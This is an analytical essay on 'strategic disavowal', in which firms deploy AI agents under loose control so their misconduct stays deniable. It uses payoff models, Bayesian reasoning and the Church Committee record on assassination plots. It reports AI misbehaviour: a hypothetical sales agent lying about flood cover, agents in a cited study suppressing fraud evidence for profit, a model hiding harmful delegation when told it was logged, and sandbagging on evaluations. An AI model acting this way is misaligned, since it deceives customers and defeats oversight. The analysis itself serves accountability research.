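# Strategic disavowal: deploying AI agents so that their misbehaviour stays deniable

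## What strategic disavowal is and how it differs from accident and negligence

Strategic disavowal means choosing to control an agent loosely, partly because one can later deny its misconduct or blame the agent for it. The principal is the person, company or state the agent acts for. For most of history the agent was human, such as an official, a militia member or a hired investigator. It can now also be an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other systems, with limited human supervision. It is hard to establish whether principals use AI agents this way, because the same outward facts also fit an accident or carelessness.

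Suppose an insurer puts an AI agent in charge of its email sales and tells it to meet the quarterly target. The agent gets the customer database, an email account and authority to quote prices. Nobody reads its messages, and the system deletes them after a week. The agent meets the target. Several hundred customers then discover that their policies do not cover floods, although the agent told them they did. The insurer replies that it never instructed the agent to lie.

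The insurer ran its agent under loose control, meaning one or more of vague goals, broad permissions, weak supervision and poor records. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, offers a test for vagueness. If nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task. "Hit the target" is hard to classify under this test because it gives a precise number but leaves the rest of the outcome open, including what customers believe they have bought.

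Customers who want redress need attribution, which means showing that the agent's act counts as the act of a particular principal. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) define the technical part of this task as linking an observed interaction to the account behind the underlying model calls, and report that victims of harmful agents cannot reliably do it. For the legal part, *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the term "thin identity" for the tie between an AI system's actions and a human principal who can answer for them. Attribution is easy here because the insurer's name is on the policies, but it doesn't show why the insurer ran the agent as it did.

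### The conditions

Strategic disavowal is possible only where five things hold:

1. The principal gains from some of the misconduct. The insurer keeps premiums that honest selling would not have brought in.
2. The principal can foresee misconduct of that kind, though perhaps not the particular lie.
3. The principal could prevent it at an acceptable cost, for instance by paying someone to read a sample of the emails.
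4. The principal leaves it possible all the same.
5. The principal can credibly deny having wanted it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an owner who takes the benefits of an agent while third parties bear the risk. The owner may escape liability by arguing that he neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's specific decision. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports a constructed scenario in which most of the leading AI agents tested chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm for the sake of company profit. One scenario cannot show how often deployed agents do this, but the result makes it harder for a firm that sets an agent to maximise revenue to claim that it could not have foreseen such behaviour.

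A merely careless insurer could meet all five conditions, because they describe only an opportunity. The definition also requires deniability to be a motive for the loose control. That means the managers would have kept tighter control if they had expected investigators to trace every false statement back to them. Deniability need not be the only motive. Supervision costs money, and a firm may well want both to save that money and to be able to deny responsibility.

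### Four insurers, one set of facts

In the first version of the story, the managers tested the agent before launch and found no false statements. They deleted emails after a week on the advice of their privacy lawyers, and nothing in the trials suggested that a sales target alone would lead to lies about flood cover. This is an honest accident, but the insurer still owes an explanation. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the family has no ground to blame the driver, but that he still owes them an account of what he did because he caused a harm he had a duty to guard against.

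In the second version, nobody tested anything because nobody thought about it, which is negligence. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) describes a similar case, in which an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame for the injuries, even though she could not have predicted or controlled what the vehicle did.

At the third insurer, a sales director hears that complaints about flood cover are rising and asks staff to stop forwarding them. This is wilful ignorance, because the director avoids confirming a fact that he suspects. He may do so largely for his own comfort. Psychologists and economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for situations that let people act selfishly without seeming, even to themselves, to have chosen to.

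The fourth director knows what a bare sales target tends to produce. She turns down a stricter set-up that the compliance department offered at modest cost, and picks the one-week deletion period so that nobody can later prove what the agent wrote. This is strategic disavowal, because she is deliberately limiting the evidence other people will have. Strategic disavowal can include wilful ignorance, since a director who has arranged not to know can truthfully deny knowledge, but does not require it.

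The director's conduct also differs from recklessness, which Königs defines as knowing of a high risk and going ahead anyway. A reckless insurer might take the same risk openly, keep full records and budget for the compensation. Her conduct falls short of what Königs calls malice, because she does not seek the customers' loss and would be just as happy if they bought the policies on honest terms.

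A customer, a journalist or a regulator looking at any of these insurers would find a sales target, broad permissions, missing emails, deceived customers and a denial. Loose control does little to distinguish the insurers, because so many principals have innocent reasons for it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that reduced supervision is part of what vendors sell, because an agent that needed approval at every step would save its user little. They audited 63 public research papers, documents and engineering notes about AI agents. Traces of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, checkpoints where someone could stop it in 6, independent checking of results in 4, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in 1. The audit covers only what developers disclose, so they may have better controls than it found. Huang cites a finding that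 only 28 per cent of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the one than under the other. If nine in ten scheming firms and nine in ten careless firms keep poor records, then finding poor records does not change the odds that a firm is scheming rather than careless.

Even wanting distance from a decision can be innocent. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people are sometimes right to let machines take over tragic choices and the responsibility for them. A hospital might have this reason for letting software rank patients for a scarce treatment. The insurer can't use this defence, because selling flood cover doesn't involve a tragic choice.

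### Three ideas that people confuse with it

The best-known related idea is the responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. An ordinary machine has a manual that specifies how it will behave. With the manual, the operator takes over control of the machine and responsibility for it, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. This arrangement fails for a learning machine because it keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the operator did nothing wrong, so Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust.

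On this account, the principal loses control because of how the technology works, whereas in strategic disavowal the principal gives control up, or declines to take it, while having the means to keep it. The two could be confused because Matthias counts supervision as impossible if it is impossible either in principle or "for economic reasons", and a firm that would rather not supervise can nearly always say that supervision is too expensive. The conditions therefore include the cost of prevention. A principal that could have had a sample of emails read for one salary was not in the position of the lift manufacturer.

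In a moral crumple zone, blame shifts the other way, from the machine to a person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they misread the state of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the coolant level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters, yet the press blamed human error. Elish says such zones can arise "accidentally or intentionally" but mainly emphasises structural causes, so the existence of a crumple zone does not prove that anyone planned it.

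A principal could deliberately create a gap in accountability. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that a mandatory human review step often works as a liability shield, because the reviewer who approved an action is blamed for it whether or not they had the time or information to judge it. An insurer that made a junior employee approve four hundred of an agent's emails an hour could blame the agent or the employee instead of the sales director.

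Agency laundering is the concept closest to strategic disavowal. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) says that someone launders her agency when she is morally responsible for a domain, gives another person, process or machine a causal part in it, and credits that intermediary with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures her own causal part, so she fails to account properly for what happened. In the paper's example, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject appoints a committee whose members she knows oppose it, then tells protesters that the committee decided. A second chair also knows that her committee will vote this way, but she appoints it out of a commitment to democratic government in the department. Only the first chair has laundered her agency, though the protesters would see the same committee and the same vote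 in both cases.

Agency laundering overlaps heavily with strategic disavowal but is the wider idea. Rubel and colleagues hold that Facebook laundered its agency in 2017 when it explained anti-Semitic advertising categories by pointing to its algorithms, and that this is true whether the company had known of the problem or had merely been negligent. Laundering can thus begin after the harm, with a misleading explanation, whereas strategic disavowal begins earlier, when the principal decides how tightly to control the agent. A launderer also vouches for the machine's reliability, but a principal disowning an AI agent is likely to stress how unpredictable it was, perhaps after advertising it as reliable.

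### Whether talk of gaps supplies the excuse

Some scholars worry that describing AI agents as autonomous helps principals avoid responsibility. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that if liability followed culpability, the people who design and operate AI agents might point to the agents' autonomy to absolve themselves. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly predicts that the more independent agency people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. Rubel and colleagues go further, arguing that a toy manufacturer that responds to an injury by declaring its learning robot too opaque to predict is using the idea of a responsibility gap to launder its agency.

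Königs gives the best reply, which is that a responsibility gap can plausibly arise only where the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. Careless and malicious people are responsible in the ordinary way, whatever machine they used. So even if responsibility gaps exist, which Rubel and colleagues leave open, they cannot excuse strategic disavowal, including the fourth insurer's.

This seems logically right, but the excuse can still work in practice, because someone must first show that the principal was careless or worse, and the missing records prevent that. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Strategic disavowal leaves an epistemic gap, because somebody is responsible but outsiders cannot tell. *Agents of Chaos* (2026)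 concludes that responsibility in current agent systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable, with the owner, the user and the deploying organisation all possible candidates. Kiener's view helps a little, because it obliges the insurer to explain itself before anyone has proved fault. But the explanation may be false, since the fourth insurer would say "We did our best" just as an honest one would.

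### What evidence could show about a hidden motive

Matthias says in a footnote on testing neural networks that people cannot look into one another's heads either, so they have to infer intentions from behaviour and tests. Some kinds of evidence support stronger inferences than others.

A formal model can show that loose control would benefit a principal under stated assumptions, but not that anyone acted on that incentive. Internal documents provide the most direct evidence of motive. One email in which the sales director rejects sampling "because then we would have to act on it" would be stronger evidence than a hundred incidents. But a principal who wants deniability has good reason not to write that email, so its absence is only weak evidence of innocence. Comparisons across many principals can reveal whether control is looser where deniability is more valuable, though such a pattern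 can't prove that any particular firm kept control loose for that reason. Laboratory experiments, unlike historical research, can vary deniability while holding everything else fixed, but their stakes are small and their settings artificial.

A single incident usually shows only that someone was harmed and that the deployer denied responsibility. It is more informative if the deployer monitored some of the agent's behaviour more closely than the rest. Suppose the insurer logged every discount the agent granted, because discounts cost it money, but logged nothing the agent wrote about cover, where the customer would bear the loss from a mistake. Expense would then be a poor explanation for the missing records, since the logging system was already running. The managers' response to the first complaints also helps distinguish strategy from accident or negligence.

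The most direct test is to remove deniability and see whether conduct changes. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports such a test on language models acting as principals, which could pass a harmful task to a subordinate model. The researchers warned the principal that they would log every action the subordinate took, trace it back and hold the principal responsible. In a DeepSeek model, harmful delegation fell from 65 to 6 per cent, and full refusals rose from 10 to 41 per cent, the same rate as when the model worked alone. A second model responded to the warning by disguising its harmful delegation better.

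The DeepSeek result is what one would expect if deniability was part of the reason for delegating. However, the principals were language models, and the warning removed their deniability, threatened consequences and drew attention to possible violations all at once. A merely negligent manager might also tighten control after reading it, because they had never considered the risk before. A cleaner experiment would tell one group of principals that harm is likely and another that harm is likely and traceable to them, then compare how closely each group supervises its agent.

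## Models of when loose control pays

A principal who would profit from some misconduct can order it, leave it possible through loose control, or prevent it. A small model shows when leaving it possible is the most profitable of the three. Set the payoff from prevention at 0, which stands for the ordinary profit from an honest agent. The other two payoffs are then gains or losses measured from that point:

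- Ordering the misconduct: G − d × a1 × S
- Loose control: q × (G − d × a2 × S) − C

G is the principal's gain from the misconduct, and S is the sanction, including fines and lost business. The chance that someone detects the misconduct is d. Investigators then attribute it to the principal with probability a1 if the principal ordered it, or a2 if the principal only left it possible. An order always produces the misconduct. A loosely controlled agent produces it with probability q and also makes errors, at an average cost of C.

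Suppose an insurance director suspects that a bare sales target will lead her AI agent to lie about flood cover. Let G be 10, S 50, d 0.4, a1 0.9, a2 0.1, q 0.3 and C 1. If she orders the lies, she gains 10 but expects a sanction of 0.4 × 0.9 × 50 = 18, for a net loss of 8. Under loose control, the expected sanction for a lie is only 0.4 × 0.1 × 50 = 2, so each lie earns her 8 on average. The agent lies three times in ten, which brings her expected gain to 2.4, or 1.4 after subtracting 1 for its other mistakes. She therefore has a reason to keep control loose even though she would never order the lies.

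These numbers are illustrative and describe no real firm. What matters is how the best choice shifts when one of them changes.

| Change from the base case | Ordering | Loose control | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 1.4 | Loose control |
| Someone detects every lie (d = 1) | −35 | 0.5 | Loose control |
| Weak sanction (S = 10) | 6.4 | 1.9 | Ordering |
| Very heavy sanction (S = 200) | −62 | −0.4 | Prevention |
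| Investigators can often trace the lie to her (a2 = 0.5) | −8 | −1 | Prevention |
| Useful lies are rare (q = 0.1) | −8 | −0.2 | Prevention |
| Other errors are costly (C = 3) | −8 | −0.6 | Prevention |

Catching every lie would not stop the director from choosing loose control, because detection shows that the agent lied but not whether she is to blame. Raising a2 is far more effective, because loose control no longer benefits her once a2 exceeds one third. Strict liability or a duty to keep records would work mainly by raising a2.

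The director does best to order the lies if the sanction is below about 23, to use loose control if it is between 23 and 167, and to prevent the lies only if it is above 167. A regulator who raised the sanction from 10 to 50 would no longer find incriminating orders in the firm's files, and might wrongly conclude that the firm had reformed.

In this model, only deniability can make loose control the best choice. Without it, a2 would equal a1, and the payoff from loose control would be q times the payoff from ordering, minus C. Loose control would then lose money whenever ordering did, and would make less than ordering whenever ordering was profitable.

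That result depends on prevention being free. With a2 at 0.9, loose control yields −3.4, so a director who would have to spend 4 on supervision would still choose loose control, whether or not the misbehaviour was deniable. An analysis in Lawfare describes this more familiar calculation, in which a company skips further safety work on an AI agent because the expected liability claims cost less than the precautions.

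### Keeping the credit and shifting the blame

Political scientists have long studied the gap between a1 and a2, with legislators as the principals and regulatory bodies as the agents. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) asked why the US Congress so often sets up an agency to regulate an industry instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. One explanation he surveys is that legislators want to avoid the political harm of regulating directly. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015) summarise the idea in *Democratic Rulemaking* as legislators delegating a difficult choice, claiming credit for solving the problem, and avoiding blame for the pain that the solution causes. In the model's terms, they keep G and lower a2.

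Fiorina called the more respectable explanations, that modern problems are too complex and legislators too busy, "largely rationalizations". He argued that politicians find the time to deal with complexity when they have an incentive to. But he offered blame-shifting as one of several compatible answers and drew no firm conclusion, so his paper makes the motive plausible without showing how common it is.

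In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan model politicians who can either set policy themselves or leave it to an expert bureaucrat, and identify conditions under which delegation gives them some plausible deniability. Voters could in principle punish legislators for delegating, but De Figueiredo and Stiglitz explain that voters may not know whether a legislator did so for a good reason, such as the agency's expertise, or a bad one, such as corruption. Companies that deploy AI agents have similar cover, because most do so for ordinary reasons.

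Self-interested principals would delegate selectively. In Alesina and Tabellini's model (*Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, 2005), politicians hand risky policies to independent bureaucracies to shift the risk and the blame, but tend to keep policies that bring them large rents or campaign contributions. By analogy, a strategic insurer would closely control the agent's pricing but not its descriptions of flood cover.

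*Plausible deniability* (Strayhorn, 2019) contains the published model closest to the payoff calculation. Politicians in it can pursue corruption directly or through an agent, but "rogue agents" occasionally pursue it on their own, so voters who discover corruption cannot be sure that the politician was behind it. In one equilibrium, voters rationally re-elect politicians after plausibly deniable corruption, and politicians delegate more of it when they expect this lenience. Real people may be more lenient still, since in the experiment in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, principals could evade blame even by delegating to an intermediary who had no power.

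Owners of AI agents can use both the law and the technology to keep a2 low. They can claim that they neither controlled nor foresaw the decision, a defence that Leibo and colleagues describe, and they can also withhold the evidence. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers can shield conduct contrary to the public interest by claiming that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the algorithm. Such claims are hard to dismiss because some are true. Disclosure can make an algorithm less informative by letting people obtain benefits they don't deserve.

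Rules that depend on the principal's intentions may also leave a gap. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that an agent's provider should answer for out-of-scope actions and missing logs, while the account holder should answer for giving an agent fraudulent instructions, intentionally authorising a malicious one, or knowingly overriding required warnings. A director who gave an agent only a sales target could say she had done none of those last three things. But the paper's general principle would count against her, because it places responsibility on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk.

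### How repetition wears out the excuse

So far a2 has been fixed, but an excuse may work less well each time it is used. By Bayes' rule, observers should start with the odds that a principal is strategic and, after each incident, multiply those odds by how many times more likely the incident was under a strategic principal than under a careful one.

Suppose observers begin with a 20 per cent probability that the insurer is strategic, or odds of 1 to 4. A strategic insurer has a 50 per cent chance of an incident in any quarter, which is higher than q because incidents here include harm that brings the insurer nothing. If a careful insurer's chance is 5 per cent, a strategic insurer is ten times as likely to have an incident. One incident therefore raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of 71 per cent. A second incident in the next quarter raises the probability to 96 per cent.

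Now suppose that AI agents are so erratic that even careful insurers have incidents in 30 per cent of quarters. A strategic insurer is then only about 1.7 times as likely as a careful one to have an incident. Suspicion rises to 29 per cent after one incident, 41 per cent after two and 54 per cent after three, and it would take nine in a row to reach 96 per cent. A regulator who acts as soon as guilt seems more likely than not would act after the first incident in the reliable industry, but only after the third in the erratic one.

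Unreliable technology therefore makes it easier to pass off deliberate misbehaviour as an accident. A strategic principal benefits from other people's genuine accidents, and so has good reason to remind everyone how often they happen.

AI agents fail innocently at some background rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "specification-execution gap", where an agent can cause a failure through runtime behaviour that its principal neither specified nor knew about. An agent may also read a task in a way no employee would, particularly when the instructions rest on unstated assumptions. The rate of innocent failure matters a great deal here, and a principal's own assurances are a poor guide to it.

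The calculation also treats each quarter as independent, but if a single software fault caused two incidents, the second adds little to the case against the insurer. Quarters without an incident lower suspicion. In the reliable industry, one such quarter after the first incident would bring it down from 71 to 57 per cent. An insurer could also replace its agent after every incident and argue that the bad record belonged to the old one.

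Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, reached a related conclusion about penalties by studying how an employer should pay a worker whose effort she cannot see. If the two shared the risk of bad luck in the way that suited them best, the worker would have too little reason to try. The employer should therefore depart from that arrangement in proportion to how strongly the result suggests that the worker slacked.

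One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also break down because of a component the repairman can't control. If the employer can't tell which component failed, she has to use one pay schedule for both kinds of breakdown. If she can tell, she does better by paying him more when the failure was outside his control.

In the case of AI agents, a regulator corresponds to the employer and the insurer to the repairman. The more often agents fail for reasons that no deployer can control, the less the regulator can learn from an incident about the insurer's care, and the milder the penalty should be. Reading an audit trail, which records who instructed an agent, what it was permitted to do and what it did, is equivalent to finding out which component broke.

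*Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) shows how keeping as few records as possible can backfire on a principal. In its model, a leader can pursue a goal openly, secretly or both ways at once. The audience sees the open action and the result, but discovers secret action only with some probability, and wants to punish leaders who are willing to use it. When discovery is likely, leaders seldom act secretly, so a success arouses little suspicion. When discovery is unlikely, the audience attributes a success to secret action if the leader did nothing in public, even without evidence of it.

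The leader's remedy is a cover story, an open action that offers another explanation for the success even if it contributed little. An insurer with no records and a sudden jump in flood-policy sales might similarly want an advertising campaign to point to. Without one, observers who know what the insurer stood to gain could treat the missing records as evidence against it.

Principals also adapt to what observers believe, which the Bayesian example leaves out. Strayhorn finds that voters' lenience does not consistently rise or fall as transparency increases or as agents grow keener on malfeasance. One likely reason is that lenience encourages politicians to delegate more corruption, which makes the next incident more suspicious. The protection from unreliable technology may therefore weaken as more principals exploit it.

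### Reasons for a principal to know less

Holmstrom's best-known result concerns the value of information, and it makes a principal who turns down cheap information look odd. He proved that any extra signal about the worker's effort, however noisy, can leave both employer and worker better off, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and use. The exception is a signal that adds nothing to what the result already reveals. Write x for the result, y for the signal and a for the worker's action. The signal is worthless only if the joint probability of x and y, given a, splits into two factors:

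f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

The signal appears only in the first factor and the action only in the second, so the signal can't help the employer infer the action once she knows the result. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) later extended the analysis to cases where Holmstrom's mathematical method may fail.

The employer does not have to watch everything. Holmstrom notes that random checks are informative, and so are checks made only after a bad result. An insurer that wanted honest sales would therefore benefit from reading a small sample of the agent's emails, or only those that led to a complaint.

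A principal who declines even this information may be saving money, since the result assumes that it is free. Deniability could also explain the choice, but it can't arise in Holmstrom's model, which contains only an employer and a worker. If a regulator can demand the records, a log that helps the director supervise her agent also helps the regulator trace its lies to her. If the log raises a2 from 0.1 to 0.5, her payoff from loose control falls from 1.4 to −1. She would then switch to prevention and earn 0, so avoiding the log is worth up to 1.4 to her.

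A principal can also have honest reasons to stay ignorant. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) shows that a principal can lose by making information about an agent's performance easier to obtain. Suppose a manager threatens to drop a supplier after any late delivery. Staying ignorant makes her threat credible, because if she could easily find out why a delivery was late, she would sometimes learn that the supplier is competent and worth keeping, and relent. A supplier who expected this would have less reason to deliver on time.

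Crémer's argument concerns commitment, so it is not evidence that principals seek deniability. It does give a principal accused of seeking deniability a respectable reason for keeping an agent at a distance. This defence is weaker for an AI agent, which, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes, faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards. The principal's ignorance does not make a threat more effective if the threat means nothing to the agent, though the threat might still discipline the company that supplies the agent.

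An AI agent could respond to incentives if its later deployment depended on how it behaved. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an agent that can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, during an evaluation. In the model, the agent performs at full capability when the results don't affect its future deployment, and its incentive to sandbag grows as the evaluator uses the results more.

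A principal might therefore have good reason to act less on what it learns. But the evaluator in this model always observes performance perfectly, and only the use of the information varies. The argument could justify keeping test results out of deployment decisions, but it gives no reason to delete them after a week.

### Whether principals want a reliable tool

The main objection to these models is that people who deploy AI agents usually want them to do as they are told. An agent with enough freedom to lie about flood cover could also promise absurd refunds or insult the firm's largest client. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that principals tend not to delegate very high-stakes tasks, because agents are unreliable and the consequences could be severe.

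Recent formal work on AI delegation largely shares the objection's starting point, treating misalignment as bad for the person who delegates. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) ask when an imperfectly aligned AI is good enough to use. They weigh how far its values diverge from the principal's against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions available to it. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who guards against a possibly misaligned AI by limiting the information it receives. In a medical setting, the designer might let the AI see evidence that a treatment will succeed but restrict evidence that the treatment will do harm.

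In other models, the AI agent itself behaves strategically. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), the agent may misreport how easy a task is, and it can profit from hiding that a task is easy only if fewer than half of agents are honest. De Chiara, Manna and Singh come closer to the question of loose control in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, which examines whether developers or operators should pay for the harm that false AI output causes. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. In their model, however, false output is a hazard to reduce, whereas the insurance director profits from it.

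In the base case, the objection succeeds whenever C is more than eight times q, because each useful lie is worth 8 after the expected sanction. If q is 0.3, unwanted errors must cost more than 2.4. This is likely when the agent handles the principal's money, runs the principal's machinery, or serves customers who would leave after one bad mistake. The objection also succeeds if the agent hardly ever misbehaves profitably. These conditions probably cover a large share of ordinary deployments, though no one can derive that share from a model.

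If better technology halved both q and C, loose control would still yield 0.7. The improvements would hurt the director more by weakening her excuse, because incidents at careful firms would become rarer and each of her own would look worse.

The objection is weakest where the principal can separate the errors it pays for from those that harm other people. An insurer can keep C low without reducing q by checking every discount the agent offers but none of its statements about cover. An agent good at guessing what its principal wanted would make this separation even easier. With q at 0.9 and C at 0.2, loose control would yield 7, five times the base case, and the principal would also have a reliable tool.

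That figure assumes that a2 stays at 0.1, which would require people to believe that an otherwise dependable agent went wrong unpredictably in exactly the place where its principal stood to gain. If a2 rose to 0.5, the expected sanction for each lie would equal the gain of 10, and loose control would lose money however often the agent lied.

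## The documentary record of plausible deniability in covert action

Companies rarely write down that they want to be able to deny what their AI agents do, but in June 1948 the US government adopted a written rule that secret operations be planned so that it could deny them. Congressional investigators later made several officials explain under oath how they had applied the rule.

The rule of plausible deniability appeared in NSC 10/2, a National Security Council directive that gave the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), then less than a year old, the job of running covert operations. Officials had to plan each operation so that outsiders would see no sign of American responsibility. If one came to light anyway, they had to ensure that "the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for it, according to the text quoted in the Office of the Historian's *U.S. Covert Actions and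 Counter-Insurgency Programs*.

NSC 10/2 is direct evidence that a government wanted deniability, but strategic disavowal also requires loose control. A state can give its spies exact orders, watch them closely and still hide its role from other states. For example, President Dwight Eisenhower himself approved the U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union, and officials had a cover story ready in case a plane came down.

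On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. Officials in Washington assumed the pilot was dead and announced that a weather research plane had strayed over the border after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, let them commit to this story. On 7 May he revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive and had recovered wreckage of the plane.

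The State Department then conceded that a spy flight had probably taken place but denied that anyone in Washington had authorised it. Khrushchev had made this denial easier by saying that Eisenhower might not have known about the flight. Eisenhower nevertheless took responsibility within days. If he had kept to the excuse, he would have been claiming that American spy planes could cross the border of a nuclear power without his knowledge. A principal who denies knowledge of an operation also admits to having lost control of it, which sometimes does more damage than accepting the blame.

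### How the doctrine turned inward

The State Department's second denial protected the president rather than the country. In 1975, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church found that officials had made a practice of protecting the president this way. The Church Committee's report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders*, covers five main cases and draws on more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses.

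| Target | What US officials did | Who approved a killing, as far as the senators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Patrice Lumumba, Congo | Started a plot and sent poison, which nobody used | The CIA's director; approval by Eisenhower was a reasonable inference but not a finding |
| Fidel Castro, Cuba | Ran failed plots from 1960 to 1965, some through gangsters | The CIA's head of covert operations, and probably its director in 1960–61 |
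| Rafael Trujillo, Dominican Republic | Gave pistols and carbines to dissidents, who shot him in 1961 | No clear approval, but President John Kennedy knew of the dissidents' plan |
| Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam | Supported the coup in which he died | Nobody |
| General René Schneider, Chile | Encouraged officers who planned to kidnap him | Nobody, though the CIA knew of the kidnapping plan |

According to the Church Committee, plausible denial was originally meant to protect the United States and its operatives if an operation was exposed. Officials then extended it to protect the president and his senior staff. Subordinates stopped briefing the president fully so that he could truthfully deny knowing about operations.

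Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations when its plots to assassinate foreign leaders began, testified that plausible deniability meant speaking to presidents in euphemisms. The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* points out that this was contradictory, because officials had to keep the truth from a president so that he could deny it, yet hint at enough of it for him to understand what they were proposing. A president could also hint at what he wanted, and either side might misunderstand the other.

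The Congo case shows how officials could come to believe in a presidential order that nobody could later trace. At a National Security Council meeting on 18 August 1960, Eisenhower expressed strong concern about Lumumba, the country's prime minister. Robert Johnson, a staff member, testified that he had understood the president to be ordering an assassination. Others who attended the council's meetings recalled no such order, and the minutes do not establish whether Eisenhower gave one.

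A week later a presidential adviser told the Special Group, the subcommittee that approved covert operations, that the situation called for "very straightforward action". The group agreed not to rule out anything that might help get rid of Lumumba. The next day Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, cabled his officer in the Congo that Lumumba's "removal" was considered an urgent objective "in high quarters". By late September the officer had received the poison.

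That officer believed that the president had approved the killing, because Bissell's assistant Joseph Scheider had told him so. Scheider got that idea from conversations with Bissell and another official. Bissell assumed that Dulles had told him of the approval, but couldn't remember when. Dulles and Eisenhower had both died before the Senate investigation.

Officials discussing Cuba talked for years of "disposing of" Castro or "knocking him off". John McCone, who succeeded Dulles in 1961, said these phrases meant replacing the Cuban government. Richard Helms, who succeeded Bissell, took them as permission to kill. He told the Church Committee that his superiors had asked the CIA to get rid of Castro and had put no limit on the means.

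What a vague instruction permitted depended a good deal on who received it, even among experienced officers. Bissell testified that he thought an assassination needed formal and explicit approval. In 1970 Helms came under similar pressure from President Richard Nixon over Chile, but he did not infer that he could kill anyone, because he had already decided against such methods. In the payoff model, a principal who gives such an instruction is betting on q, the chance that the agent will do the useful but forbidden thing unasked.

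One senator compared this to Henry II of England, who asked who would rid him of a troublesome priest but never said "murder him". Helms accepted the comparison and said he and his colleagues felt they were "hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

### What the senators could not settle

Superiors had several chances to forbid the plots. In May 1962 CIA officials told Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that the agency had tried to have Castro killed before the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. By their account, he was annoyed at not being consulted rather than at the attempt itself. They also left him believing the plot was over, though it was still going on.

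That August someone raised the subject of assassination at a meeting on Cuba. McCone said he had objected at once, but William Harvey, the officer running the plot, may have thought McCone objected only to putting it in writing. No CIA director banned assassination in writing until 1972.

President Kennedy's cable about Trujillo reads most like a denial prepared in advance. On 29 May 1961, the day before Trujillo was shot, Kennedy told the US representative in the Dominican Republic that as a matter of general policy the United States could not condone assassination. In the same cable he promised to recognise the dissidents' government if they succeeded.

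According to the Church Committee, Kennedy may have been stating a sincere objection in the cable, avoiding a later charge of shared responsibility, or both. By then his officials had refused the dissidents' request for machine guns, which fits all three readings. Investigators could not establish the president's motive even though they had his own words.

Throughout the investigation, the senators could not tell whether the evidence was inconclusive because plausible denial had worked, or because control was so poor that officials had plotted to kill foreign leaders on their own authority. An outsider would have the same difficulty telling the strategic insurer from the negligent one.

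Some of the confusion served the agents rather than the presidents. Harvey said it had been too early to tell McCone about the gangster plot in April 1962 and too late in August, when Harvey had decided to end it. Other officials thought the matter was too sensitive to discuss, or that someone else should report it. Harvey and Helms also argued that Dulles's approval had carried over to McCone, his successor, so McCone didn't need to be told. The Church Committee found these excuses inconsistent and inadequate. An agent who says he kept his superior uninformed to protect that superior may have done it to avoid a refusal.

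The senators described strategic disavowal almost exactly when they warned that policymakers might "use loose general instructions to evade responsibility for embarrassing activities". But they listed this as a danger of the system and did not find that any named president had done it.

Nixon's handling of Chile comes closest. In September 1970 he ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist who had won the presidential election, from taking office. He also told CIA officials not to consult the committee that normally approved covert operations. The senators called this a "blank check" and thought it might have contributed to Schneider's death. Nixon clearly bypassed the committee on purpose, but it is harder to say whether he wanted deniability, speed or fewer leaks.

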